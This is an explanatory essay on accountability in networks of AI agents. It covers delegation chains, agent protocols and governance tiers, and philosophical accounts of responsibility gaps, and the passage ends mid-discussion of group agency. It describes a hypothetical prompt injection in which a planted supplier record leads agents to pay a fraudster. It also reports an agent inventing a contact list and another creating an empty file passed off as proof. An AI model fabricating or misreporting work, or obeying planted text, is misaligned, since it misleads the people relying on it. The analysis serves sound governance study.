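# Accountability and Security in Networks of Autonomous AI Agents

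## What are networks of autonomous agents, and what does accountability for them mean?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by planning, acting through software tools and observing the results. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its developer is the company that builds it, and its deployer is the organisation that puts it to use; one company can be both. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose outputs affect one another's actions. It may span several companies that each built one agent and know little about the other agents. If the agents together lose someone's money or leak someone's records, it can be hard to say who should explain what happened, who deserves blame and who has to pay.

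### How an agent works and how it hands work on

Unlike a chatbot that answers a single question, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Australian research body Gradient Institute for the Australian government, describes this loop. A large language model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools available to it, observes the outcome and plans again. An agent tasked with buying printer paper might plan to compare three shops, run a search, find that one shop has closed, and revise the plan. Software called a harness turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and can halt the loop at set points until a person approves. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, such as web access, files and memory. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean only that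 the agent's outputs would count as planning if a human produced them, without attributing understanding, intent or moral agency to the agent.

Agents can affect each other through any shared channel, such as a message, a call from one program to another, or a file that both can edit. In many systems, a central agent called an orchestrator splits a task into parts and assigns them to other agents, its sub-agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that sub-agents generally do not see the whole task, so they are poorly placed to notice if the orchestrator divides it badly or picks the wrong specialist. In other systems, the agents coordinate as peers, without a central agent.

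*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, argues that delegation hands over authority and responsibility as well as work, and therefore affects who must account for the result. A sub-agent may delegate part of its task to another agent, which may do the same. A delegation chain is the sequence of principals and agents through which a task and the authority to do it pass.

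*Overlaying Governance* (2026) compares such chains with contract law, where delegation means that one party transfers its contractual duties to another. The comparison is limited because a chain of agents forms while the agents work, so a principal may be unable to list in advance every party that will handle the task. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. In its example, Alice owns a trading agent and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires, but Alice remains accountable as the owner.

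When one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, the first may be unable to monitor the third. Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons: the first and third may have no contract with each other, the second may not want to reveal its supplier to its client, and the three may use different monitoring systems. They propose that the second agent monitor the third and send a signed report up the chain. This helps only if the second agent monitors competently and honestly, which the first has to establish in some other way. They also worry that, because present agents carry out any request that does not trigger a safety filter, a small misunderstanding at the top of a long chain can pass all the way down without any agent questioning it.

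### How agents of different companies communicate

Agents with different makers need a common way to find and address each other. Two open standards serve this purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and databases, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to other agents. Before A2A, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), developers had to write new code for every pairing of agents built on different frameworks. Now an agent can publish an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then read the card and delegate a task to the first agent without a human connecting the two.

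It is less clear how much delegation between companies already happens. The A2A project reports more than 150 backing organisations and live use in supply chains and financial services. Rijo (2026) reports in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that 5 of 22 AI firms use the standard. These reports can both be right, since backing a standard takes less work than building on it. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026, they found few organisations that deliberately connected agents to each other. The main exception was coding tools, in which an orchestrator starts several workers in parallel.

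Eon, a cloud data company and early user of the A2A protocol, runs an assistant that passes questions to specialist agents, three of them outside its own service. Its engineers wanted the answers to depend on who was asking, because a term like "active customer" can mean different things to different teams. As they recount in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the protocol has no standard place to state who is asking, so they put the user's identity in the label that marks a conversation. This works because Eon controls both ends. It might not work between parties that don't know each other, and an agent could then receive a request with no reliable indication of the person behind it, which matters for accountability.

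### A fraudulent purchase

Suppose a hospital asks agent A, which belongs to company X, to buy medical supplies. A delegates the search for a supplier to agent B, which belongs to company Y. B finds a false supplier record that a fraudster put on a web page and returns it to A. A is supposed to check the record before ordering but does not, and passes the order to agent C, which belongs to company Z and makes the payment. C also skips its own check and sends €50,000 to the fraudster.

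In the terms above, the hospital is the principal, A is the orchestrator, and B and C are sub-agents. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text planted on a page works on an agent as an instruction. Most parts of this example already exist. Reid and colleagues describe agents from the firm Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though humans still negotiate for the suppliers. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders of two banks authorise an agent to complete a purchase. A chain of three companies' agents with no human in it goes only slightly beyond what Reid and colleagues found to be common.

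### Three governance tiers

The rules that the hospital and the companies share determine how far any of them could have looked into this chain, and whether they could have stopped it. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. If the hospital ran A, B and C itself, it could set each agent's goal and permissions, keep a single log across all three and shut any of them down. It still might not understand everything the agents were doing, since they can act faster than people can review them. Reid and colleagues also warn that organisations may place themselves in this tier by mistake. A company that built its system to deal with human customers is no longer in the tier once a customer sends an agent instead.

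Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace. Reid and colleagues compare this to air travel. A flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine, although it involves two national regulators, because both work within an international framework. If X, Y and Z had joined such a scheme, X would see A's records but could not inspect how Y designed or configured B, or what B was doing at a given moment. X would influence Y through the agreement, which can allocate liability and settle disputes, and through shared infrastructure such as identity checks and common message formats.

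X also could not undo a completed deal by itself. Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer who authorises a procurement agent to spend $20,000, realises that the limit should have been $10,000, and corrects it while the agent is still negotiating. Because the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, it closes the deal above the new limit, and the buyer's only recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

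Open environments have no common authority. If A had picked B from a public directory, X might not know who was behind B, what its incentives were, or even whether B was an AI agent. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. An organisation still controls which tools its own agent has, how much it may spend, and with whom it deals. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as untrusted. Participants can also adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation, but the infrastructure for these is immature and nobody can compel an outsider to use it.

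An organisation's tier depends on where it chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of what they can do. But the tiers do not sort real cases perfectly. Even if X, Y and Z had a thorough agreement, it would not bind anyone on the open web, where the false record came from.

### Why checking each agent is not enough

Reid and colleagues argue that a system of agents can be unsafe even if every company makes its own agent safe. First, some failures arise only when agents interact. Second, some failures cannot be broken down into the faults of individual agents, so the system itself has to be governed. Third, one agent's error can spread and grow as other agents build on it.

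Their 2025 report uses a hypothetical manufacturer to show how an error spreads. A forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery, and a planning agent receives the inflated figure in turn. The procurement agent did its job correctly given the number it received.

Something similar happened in practice in mid-2025, when several agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage. OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. This is a single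 episode with models that are now old, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur. A more truthful o3 would have prevented it, but much of the wasted effort came from the shared file, which a test of o3 alone would not have included.

The best evidence of failures that no single agent commits comes from simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Customers paid more even though the algorithms had no explicit channel of communication and each could have been setting its prices sensibly in response to the others.

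Human organisations have long managed unreliable people, and some of their methods carry over to agents, including audit trails, narrow permissions and the rule that whoever initiates a payment should not also approve it. But that rule does little if the second party does not check the payment. In the hospital case, different parties handled ordering and paying, but the money still went out. Other methods carry over badly because agents can pass on an error before a person can step in, one flaw can recur in every copy of an agent, and the threat of dismissal does not deter software.

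### Four senses of responsibility

The question "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and much confusion about AI agents comes from mistaking one meaning for another.

A party is causally responsible for an outcome if its conduct helped bring the outcome about. Moral responsibility is more demanding. It means being a fitting target of praise or blame, and philosophers usually hold that it requires a person to have had enough control over what happened and to have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who held that force and ignorance can make an act involuntary but did not excuse people whose ignorance was their own fault. This exception matters for companies that could have found out how their agents behave but did not try.

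The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a company's board. The actor must explain and justify its conduct afterwards, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, publishing a log does not amount to accountability unless someone has the standing to question it and act on the answer. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty.

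Causal responsibility, blame, accountability and liability can fall on different parties. Suppose a nurse starts an infusion pump exactly as the manual instructs, and a hidden software defect gives the patient ten times the right dose. The nurse is causally responsible but not to blame, because the nurse could not have known about the defect. The head of the hospital, who bought a certified pump in good faith, must still explain the purchase to the health inspectorate. Under European product law, the firm that imported the pump may have to compensate the patient even if it did nothing wrong. A technician who saw the same fault a week earlier and told nobody deserves blame, but no forum will call the technician to account unless someone finds out.

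Reid and colleagues make a related distinction between finding the agent that caused a failure and finding the principal who authorised it. An organisation can find the agent but not the principal, for instance when several people's agents act through one shared account. The researchers hold that an AI system cannot be sanctioned or held answerable, so they ask for an identifiable party who answers for each agent's actions and for the limits placed on it.

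Under that principle, X would answer for A, Y for B and Z for C in the hospital case. X could say that A relied on a specialist search service, Y that B only proposed a supplier, and Z that C paid an order that had come through the proper channel. Each account might be true, but the hospital would still be €50,000 short and nobody would answer for the purchase as a whole. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

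## Is any person morally responsible when the harm comes from many agents?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper about government officials. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected two common solutions. One is to hold whoever is highest in the chain of command responsible, even if that person neither knew of the decision nor could have changed it. The other is to hold everyone in the group, or the group as a whole, responsible, which treats the official who designed a bad policy the same as the clerk who typed it. Thompson preferred to judge people one by one, by asking whether each person's act or omission contributed to the outcome and, if so, whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

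In the hospital case, this method immediately identifies one guilty person, the fraudster who planted the false supplier record. But other people may also be to blame, just as a guard who left a door open may share the blame for a burglary. The hospital could also have lost the same €50,000 with no criminal involved, if B had returned an old record of a supplier that had since gone bankrupt. It is harder to determine whether anyone at the hospital or at companies X, Y and Z is to blame.

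### How computing hides the people to blame

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her argument for machine learning. Her argument starts from Joel Feinberg's account of blame, on which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action. Nissenbaum feared that nobody in a computerised society would step forward to answer for such harms, and she identified four barriers to accountability.

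When many hands contribute to a harm, it is hard to see who caused it. Nissenbaum found this problem at four levels: companies in which nobody makes all the decisions, teams that each write one part of a program, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that can fail by itself. The hospital case involves all four, even without counting the agents.

Her second barrier is the habit of calling errors "bugs", as if they were a natural hazard, which makes it hard to see that anyone was at fault. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more believable, because some error really is statistical. In their example, the developers of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94% can describe any misdiagnosis as one of the errors they expected. Z could likewise say that C skips its check in a small share of payments and that the hospital was unlucky.

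The third barrier is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the death but had no intent. Her fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim the rights of owners but disclaim the duties in their terms of service. For example, Y might state in its terms that customers use B's search results at their own risk.

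Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to how companies make and sell software, which could change. They also call tracing harm through borrowed components an "addressable technical challenge". If they are right, somebody is to blame for the hospital's loss, and better records and stricter professional standards would show who. But complete records might show that no person was to blame for the loss.

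### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this happens with machines that learn from experience. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, recounts the contrast from which Matthias began. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, people trace the error to its designers, or sometimes to its owners, because they control how it operates. Matthias held that this tracing fails for a learning machine. His argument has four steps:

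1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if the person can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. Nobody can predict and control a learning machine well enough, because its behaviour depends on its experience as well as on its programming.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of what the machine does.

Society must then either use such machines and accept that nobody will answer for some of the harm, or give up the machines and their benefits.

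Agents like A, B and C do not quite fit this description, because the language model inside an agent usually stays fixed between updates. An agent's behaviour is still hard to predict because it depends on the text the agent reads. B, for example, read a web page that nobody at Y had seen. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that responsibility gaps can also arise without any learning machine, for instance in bureaucracies and corporations. So the argument depends on unpredictability, and learning is one source of it.

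Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. He considered a case in which such a weapon kills people it should have spared, and ruled out one candidate for responsibility after another.

1. A war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmer is not responsible, because an autonomous system can make choices that its programmer neither intended nor could predict.
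3. The commander is not responsible, because the weapon picks its own targets, so the order to use it did not settle who would die.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because only something that can suffer can be punished, and a machine cannot suffer.
5. There are no other candidates, so nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compared blaming the programmer to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. His premise about just war rests on respect for the enemy, which requires that whoever kills an enemy ensure that a person can be held responsible for the death. Few people would say that a loss of €50,000 creates the same obligation, so Sparrow's argument, applied to the hospital case, could at most show that a responsibility gap exists, not that hospitals must stop using purchasing agents.

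Elimination also becomes a weaker argument as the number of parties grows. The programmer and the commander could each be partly responsible even if neither is wholly responsible. And with three companies, their suppliers and a hospital, it is hard to know when the list of candidates is complete.

Sparrow's reason for denying that the machine can be responsible holds for only one sense of "responsible". *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* observes that Sparrow is mainly concerned with whether an AI system can deserve punishment, while other philosophers use the word to mean an obligation to explain and justify conduct. The next section considers whether an AI system or a company can itself be responsible.

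### Four gaps in one purchase

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that the debate has run together at least four problems, which have different causes and need different remedies.

A culpability gap exists when everyone who contributed to a wrong has a legitimate excuse. The hospital's buyer did not know that A would consult B, and Y's engineers could not read every web page before B did. X and Z could each point to another company's part in the chain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can expect such excuses will try less hard to prevent harm. Victims are also less likely to get compensation, and they may direct their anger at a scapegoat.

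A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain why something was done, though they would ordinarily be able to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to a patient because an opaque system helped to produce it. At the hospital, a nurse might ask the buyer why the gloves never arrived and who chose that supplier. The buyer can reply only that an agent chose it. An engineer at X can show what A received from B, but not why B picked that record. This gap would exist even if the supplier had been genuine, though perhaps nobody would have asked.

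Public accountability gaps affect bodies with a public function. If the hospital is public, its managers must explain the purchase to a forum such as a health authority. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems have moved discretion from officials who met citizens to programmers and data analysts, many of whom work for private contractors. Similarly, a public employee used to choose the hospital's supplier, and now the choice depends partly on settings at X and Y. X and Y do not answer to the health authority and may call the settings trade secrets.

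The active responsibility gap arises before any harm, when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or recognise it but lack the skill or motivation to act on it. Y's engineers may believe that their job ends once B returns relevant results. An engineer at Z may know that C skips checks when it is busy but be reluctant to fix this because of a target for payment speed. Closing this gap can also help close the culpability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on public roads can fairly be blamed for a crash. By the same reasoning, a manager at X who had accepted the duty to verify suppliers, and who knew A's limits, could not plead ignorance when A failed to verify one.

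### Does anyone escape blame by being careless?

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that the culpability gap is significant. He defines a responsibility gap as a case where a system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle and sends it out without trying to foresee or reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted its movements, but she is plainly to blame because she should have taken more care.

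Autonomy does not excuse negligence, and it excuses recklessness and malice even less. A responsibility gap could therefore arise only when everyone took due care. Königs asks those who believe in such gaps to describe a case in which careful conduct is blameless because the system was autonomous, but would have been blameworthy if an ordinary machine had done the damage. He finds that they have not done so. He also argues that the gaps that remain are fairly harmless. If careless people still face blame, demands for compensation and punishment, they still have reasons to be careful, which removes the worry about incentives.

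Königs questions the premise that responsibility requires control over the particular thing the machine does. The engineer in his example could not foresee the particular accident, but she could foresee that accidents of that kind would happen. Similarly, in the hospital case, nobody at X could have predicted that B would find this false record on this day, but prompt injection is a well-known risk. If X knew that A sometimes skipped its check and still let A place orders without one, X was careless. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, trace an agent's recklessness either to reckless users whose attitudes it matches or to makers who designed it badly. Either explanation would trace A's skipped check back to a person.

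But Königs does not say what due care would require in a chain. In his example, one engineer designs, builds, programs and operates the vehicle alone. Königs explains in a footnote that he chose this setup to avoid the problem of many hands. He expects some of his findings to apply to that problem, but does not show which.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make a similar complaint against Simpson and Müller, who in 2016 compared AI accidents to bridge collapses. When a bridge falls although everyone took reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is to blame, provided that it has made such failures as rare as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what precautions are reasonable for AI, so the comparison assumes what it needs to show. Letting engineers set the standard is also risky, because experts may in good faith find themselves blameless by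 a standard that the public would reject. The comparison is even weaker for the hospital's chain, because inspectors can examine a whole bridge before it opens, whereas A, B and C formed a system only during the purchase.

In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne objects to Königs's claim that responsibility gaps may exist without being a problem. Champagne argues that people cannot be indifferent to such a gap, by its very nature. The dispute is partly about words. Königs accepts that one could define a gap as a case in which somebody ought to be responsible, but says he would then deny that gaps exist. Because philosophers define the term so differently, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept defective and would replace it with two, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Whichever definition is used, the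 hospital would still want to know whether anyone owes it an answer after everyone has taken due care.

### Does responsibility depend on a fixed amount of control?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technologies. People constantly hold each other responsible despite imperfect knowledge and control. A parent who forgets a child at school did not choose to forget, but others still expect an explanation, an apology and a change of habits. *Find the Gap* agrees that if a lack of knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, we could not make sense of responsibility among humans.

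Tigard thus rejects the premise that a person must meet a fixed standard of prediction and control to be responsible. In the hospital case, the process could start with a demand for an explanation. X might apologise, change how A works and ask Y to do the same for B, and these responses would be part of what makes X responsible. Tigard also favours making the systems themselves more answerable to the people they affect, although he accepts that a machine cannot answer as a moral agent.

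*Find the Gap* argues that Tigard does not clearly explain what justifies these practices. Drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, it argues that they are justified because holding people responsible helps make them more responsible agents. That would justify blaming X if the blame made its staff more careful, but it would not by itself make the blame fair. A flexible practice can also go wrong by blaming whoever is nearest. A later section discusses the "moral crumple zone", in which the person blamed is a human supervisor who had little control.

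Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think this disagreement rests on an older one about the place of "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude, in a theory of responsibility. If being responsible just means being a fitting target of these attitudes within a shared practice, then people can extend the practice to agents, as Tigard wants. But if the fairness of resentment depends on facts about control, as Matthias's argument requires, then extending the practice does not create responsibility where control is missing.

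### Do supervisors, or those who start the system, answer for it?

Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that the debate misdescribes what automated machines do. An automated car or military robot has a kind of agency, since it can pursue a goal and adjust to its surroundings, but it works together with humans who give it the goal, watch its performance, and can stop or update it. Nyholm argues that the humans are responsible because they are in charge of this collaboration.

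Nyholm therefore rejects the premise that nobody has enough control. He argues that the relevant control is over the collaboration, which a supervisor can have without predicting each move. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) classify such arguments as denials of a responsibility gap, because people who make them think familiar ways of assigning responsibility still work.

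This is persuasive for A alone, since X can monitor A and the hospital can decide what A may buy. It is less persuasive for the whole purchase, because no person was the senior partner throughout. X supervises A but cannot update B, and the hospital set the goal but did not know that B existed. The purchase involved three supervised collaborations, and the harm arose in the handover from one to the next.

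Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, looks instead for the person who started the machine. He imagines a fully automated car factory that works only after a human presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car around it. Calderonio accepts that holding the human entirely responsible for the new design may be too much. But he denies that the robots acted, since they only carried out a program that allowed for such adaptation. He argues that a machine cannot refuse to start, whereas a person woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed. He applies this to Sparrow's commander, who could choose whether to activate the weapon and foresee that it might make mistakes. Calderonio concludes that the commander is open to blame because the start button "contains the last relevant will" behind the harm.

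Like Nyholm, Calderonio holds that human control remains. But he locates it in the moment when a person starts the machine, and he holds that person responsible for what follows. Foreseeing that something may go wrong is not enough for blame, however. The hospital could also foresee that a human buyer would sometimes be deceived, and it would not be at fault merely for employing one. Calderonio therefore needs some standard of care, which brings his position close to Königs's. He hopes to narrow the gap but allows that his argument may not close it entirely.

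A chain of agents is harder to judge because it is started at several points. Y and Z may have switched on their services months earlier. A message from A then set B working, and another message set C working. The last person to act before the purchase was probably the hospital employee who typed the request, but that employee knew the least about B and C and works for the victim. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports a related view that fits the case better, that people become responsible by choosing to deploy a system they neither understand nor control. On this view the candidates are X, Y and Z, but each of them deployed only one agent.

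### Responsibility without fault

In 2016 Luciano Floridi proposed an account of moral responsibility designed for networks. It concerns good or bad outcomes that result from many small interactions between people, machines or both, where each interaction is morally neutral or nearly so. The petrol stations in the previous section nearly fit this description, since perhaps nobody did wrong by setting any single price.

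Floridi proposed that, by default, everyone whose action contributed causally to a harm that comes from many agents is fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. A participant can escape this "faultless responsibility" by showing that they did not really contribute. Floridi drew part of the idea from strict liability in law, which imposes a duty to pay without proof of fault, and part from backpropagation, which trains a neural network by making small corrections to all the connections that contributed to an error in its output. He added that the participants should know about the rule in advance and know that the others know, so that they have a reason to watch one another. The aim is to improve the network's outcomes, and deciding who deserves punishment is a separate matter.

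According to this reply, responsibility does not require control and knowledge. This is an advantage when agents interact quickly and often, because X, Y, Z and the hospital would each have a reason to repair their part of the chain without waiting for an inquiry to find which of them was at fault.

One drawback of Floridi's proposal is that a company that checked every supplier carefully would be just as responsible as one that checked none, unless it could show that it had not contributed. Thompson objected to collective responsibility for much the same reason. It is also unclear where the network ends, since the company that trained the language model inside B contributed causally, as did the host of the fraudster's web page. If all of them are fully responsible, somebody still has to decide who repairs what. Most importantly, Floridi answers a different question from Matthias, who asked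 whom it would be fair to blame. A person can accept faultless responsibility and still agree with Matthias that nobody can fairly be blamed.

People may also take responsibility voluntarily. Danaher calls this "responsibilisation" and discusses it for tragic choices, in which every option is morally bad in some way. Lang and colleagues extend it to decisions made under unavoidable uncertainty, such as a radiologist's decision to defer to an opaque AI system. X could announce that it will answer for every purchase that A begins, whichever agents A brings in. The hospital would then have somebody to turn to, but X may not volunteer, because X, Y and Z can each wait for another to do so.

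### Does the word "autonomous" deflect blame?

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that the language of the debate already favours the makers of agents. Engineers call a system autonomous when it can operate without a prompt at each step. Immanuel Kant used autonomy to mean a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law, which he saw as the basis of moral responsibility. No current AI system is autonomous in Kant's sense. But when a company blames a failure on its system's autonomous behaviour, the word still carries some of Kant's meaning, and the company appears to have explained the failure without naming anyone.

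Their example is an agent that deletes a company's live software. A person defined the agent's permissions, other people designed its training, and someone authorised its use. Describing the deletion as the agent's decision hides these choices. Medsker and Virmani add that systems sold as autonomous often depend on largely unseen workers, such as data annotators and content moderators, to correct the systems' errors.

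They use "accountability vacuum" for a condition in which AI systems can take consequential actions faster than anyone can assign responsibility or remedy the harm. They name three causes: no single party controls every link in the chain of events, the systems act too fast for people to intervene, and existing laws and norms do not fit such failures. The phrase is older. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, credits it to Mukherjee and Chang (2025), who wrote that responsibility evaporates because agentic AI has operational autonomy. Medsker and Virmani object to this kind of explanation.

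Their objection updates Nissenbaum's point about blaming the computer, and it is a good reason to distrust a company that says "the agent did it". It is weaker against the philosophical argument. Matthias needs only the claim that people cannot predict or control the machine well enough, which can be true of a system with no moral autonomy. The objection is stronger against Sparrow, because his comparison with grown children suggests autonomy in something closer to Kant's sense. Calderonio also disputes that comparison, arguing that AI systems, unlike children, never leave the care of their users.

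Medsker and Virmani also go too far when they say that what looks like a system's decision is always the result of objectives and constraints that humans chose. Humans did choose the permissions of A, B and C, but nobody at X, Y or Z chose to put these three agents together. Medsker and Virmani also say that an agent's actions arise from interactions that no individual fully controls, which conflicts with their claim.

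### What many agents add

When a single agent causes harm, the many hands belong to people. Cooper and colleagues trace the people involved in making a machine learning model, from those who define the problem and collect the data to those who train, test and monitor the result. Many companies start from a model that another company has already trained, which involves still more people. A chain of agents adds a layer of machines. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* calls this the "problem of many things", in which technologies and artefacts further complicate the search for a responsible party. Even after finding the agent that went wrong, an investigator of the hospital's loss would still have to search among the people behind it.

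Blame works differently in the machine layer than in Thompson's government office. An official can ask a colleague what a document means, refuse to sign it or warn a superior, and is blameworthy for staying silent. A, B and C could exchange messages too, but if C fails to raise a doubt, there is no silent official to blame, and the remaining question is whether somebody at Z should have made C raise it. The records may not help much either. By Solozobov's analysis of the evidence that automated decision systems leave behind, a system of fixed rules supplies five of six necessary kinds by construction, and a system of agents supplies none. He assessed designs and did not measure working systems.

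Many agents also form combinations that nobody chose. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a network around an automated car that includes a driver, a manufacturer, two software suppliers, data from other drivers and several public agencies. Most of those parties are known before the car leaves the factory, whereas A found B during the purchase. If A can choose among 20 search agents and 15 payment agents, it can form 300 different chains, and adding a step with ten options raises that to 3,000. X might therefore test A thoroughly but never test the chain that served the hospital.

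Such a chain could cause harm even if every company took reasonable care. Suppose, for illustration, that A and C each miss one false supplier in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same one only once in 10,000 cases, and X and Z could each reasonably regard the combined risk as low. But if both agents run on the same language model and the same false records deceive both, the pair misses one in 100. The second check then adds nothing, and the risk is a hundred times higher than either company had reason to think. X knows how often A fails, and Z knows how often C fails, but neither knows that the agents share a model.

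This may be the careful but harmful conduct that Königs asked for, though he could reply that it isn't a responsibility gap in his sense. X and Z are blameless mainly because they knew too little about each other, not because A and C are autonomous. Two human auditors who had learned from the same faulty textbook could fail in the same way. The AI case differs because many agents can run copies of one model at once, and two companies whose agents met a minute ago have had no time to compare methods.

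Somebody may still be to blame for an earlier decision. Somebody at X decided to let A choose its partners freely, and that person could foresee that A would sometimes form chains nobody had tested. If X had no good reason to allow this for payments of €50,000, the decision was careless, and the hospital has somebody to blame. If X did have a good reason, for instance that open search had saved hospitals money and had a good safety record, there may be nobody to blame. A later section describes formal work on whether designers can arrange decisions so that harm never occurs without somebody to blame.

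Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a test that a company can apply before any harm occurs. For each relevant action of a system, at least one person involved in its design or use should know well enough what the system can and cannot do. That person should also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the action, and be able to take on that responsibility. Nobody passed this test for the hospital's purchase, since nobody knew the limits of all three agents. Someone could have passed if X had restricted A to a short list of search and payment agents that X's staff had tested together. A would then have missed any supplier that only an unlisted agent could find.

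## Can a group or an AI system be responsible in its own right?

A hospital that had lost €50,000 would complain to company X before complaining to any of its engineers. People often say that a company lied or was careless without having a particular employee in mind. If such statements can be literally true, X may be to blame even if none of its employees is. The same might be true of A, or of A, B and C as a group.

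The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, takes this case from the philosopher Philip Pettit and argues that some companies can be responsible over and above their members, but only if they are the right kind of entity. In his view, a company is not to blame just because nobody else would be. Pedestrians hurt in a freak stampede may also want someone to blame, but that does not make the crowd responsible.

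### When a group counts as an agent

List and Pettit developed their theory in the 2011 book *Group Agency*. They define an agent as something that has beliefs about how things are and goals for how they should be, and that can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. Even a thermostat can fit this definition. The definition also does not include consciousness, which List thinks companies lack.

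The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talk of a group's beliefs was a metaphor. He wrote that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means that most workers are. List replies that if a science cannot explain something's behaviour without treating it as an agent, there is reason to think it is one. Economists, for example, explain what firms do by treating them as agents that seek profit, and theorists of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. This reason is provisional, because a better theory might not need group agents.

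This argument does not apply to many groups. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs share an intention, and villagers maintaining a well cooperate, but an observer can explain what each group does by looking at its individual members.

### How a group can judge differently from its members

List and Pettit think Quinton's shorthand is not enough because a company's beliefs can differ from those of most of its members. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes the "discursive dilemma" as central to their case. The dilemma developed from a puzzle about courts that Kornhauser and Sager published in 1986.

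Suppose a three-member panel at X must decide whether A may place orders without human approval. Under X's rules, A may do so if and only if it checks suppliers reliably and X could recover a mistaken payment. The members judge as follows.

| | Does A check reliably? | Could X recover the payment? | May A order alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
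| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the panel votes only on the conclusion, which *Paradoxes* calls the conclusion-based procedure, A will need approval. If it votes on the premises and applies the rule (the premise-based procedure), A will order alone, although two of the three members think it should not.

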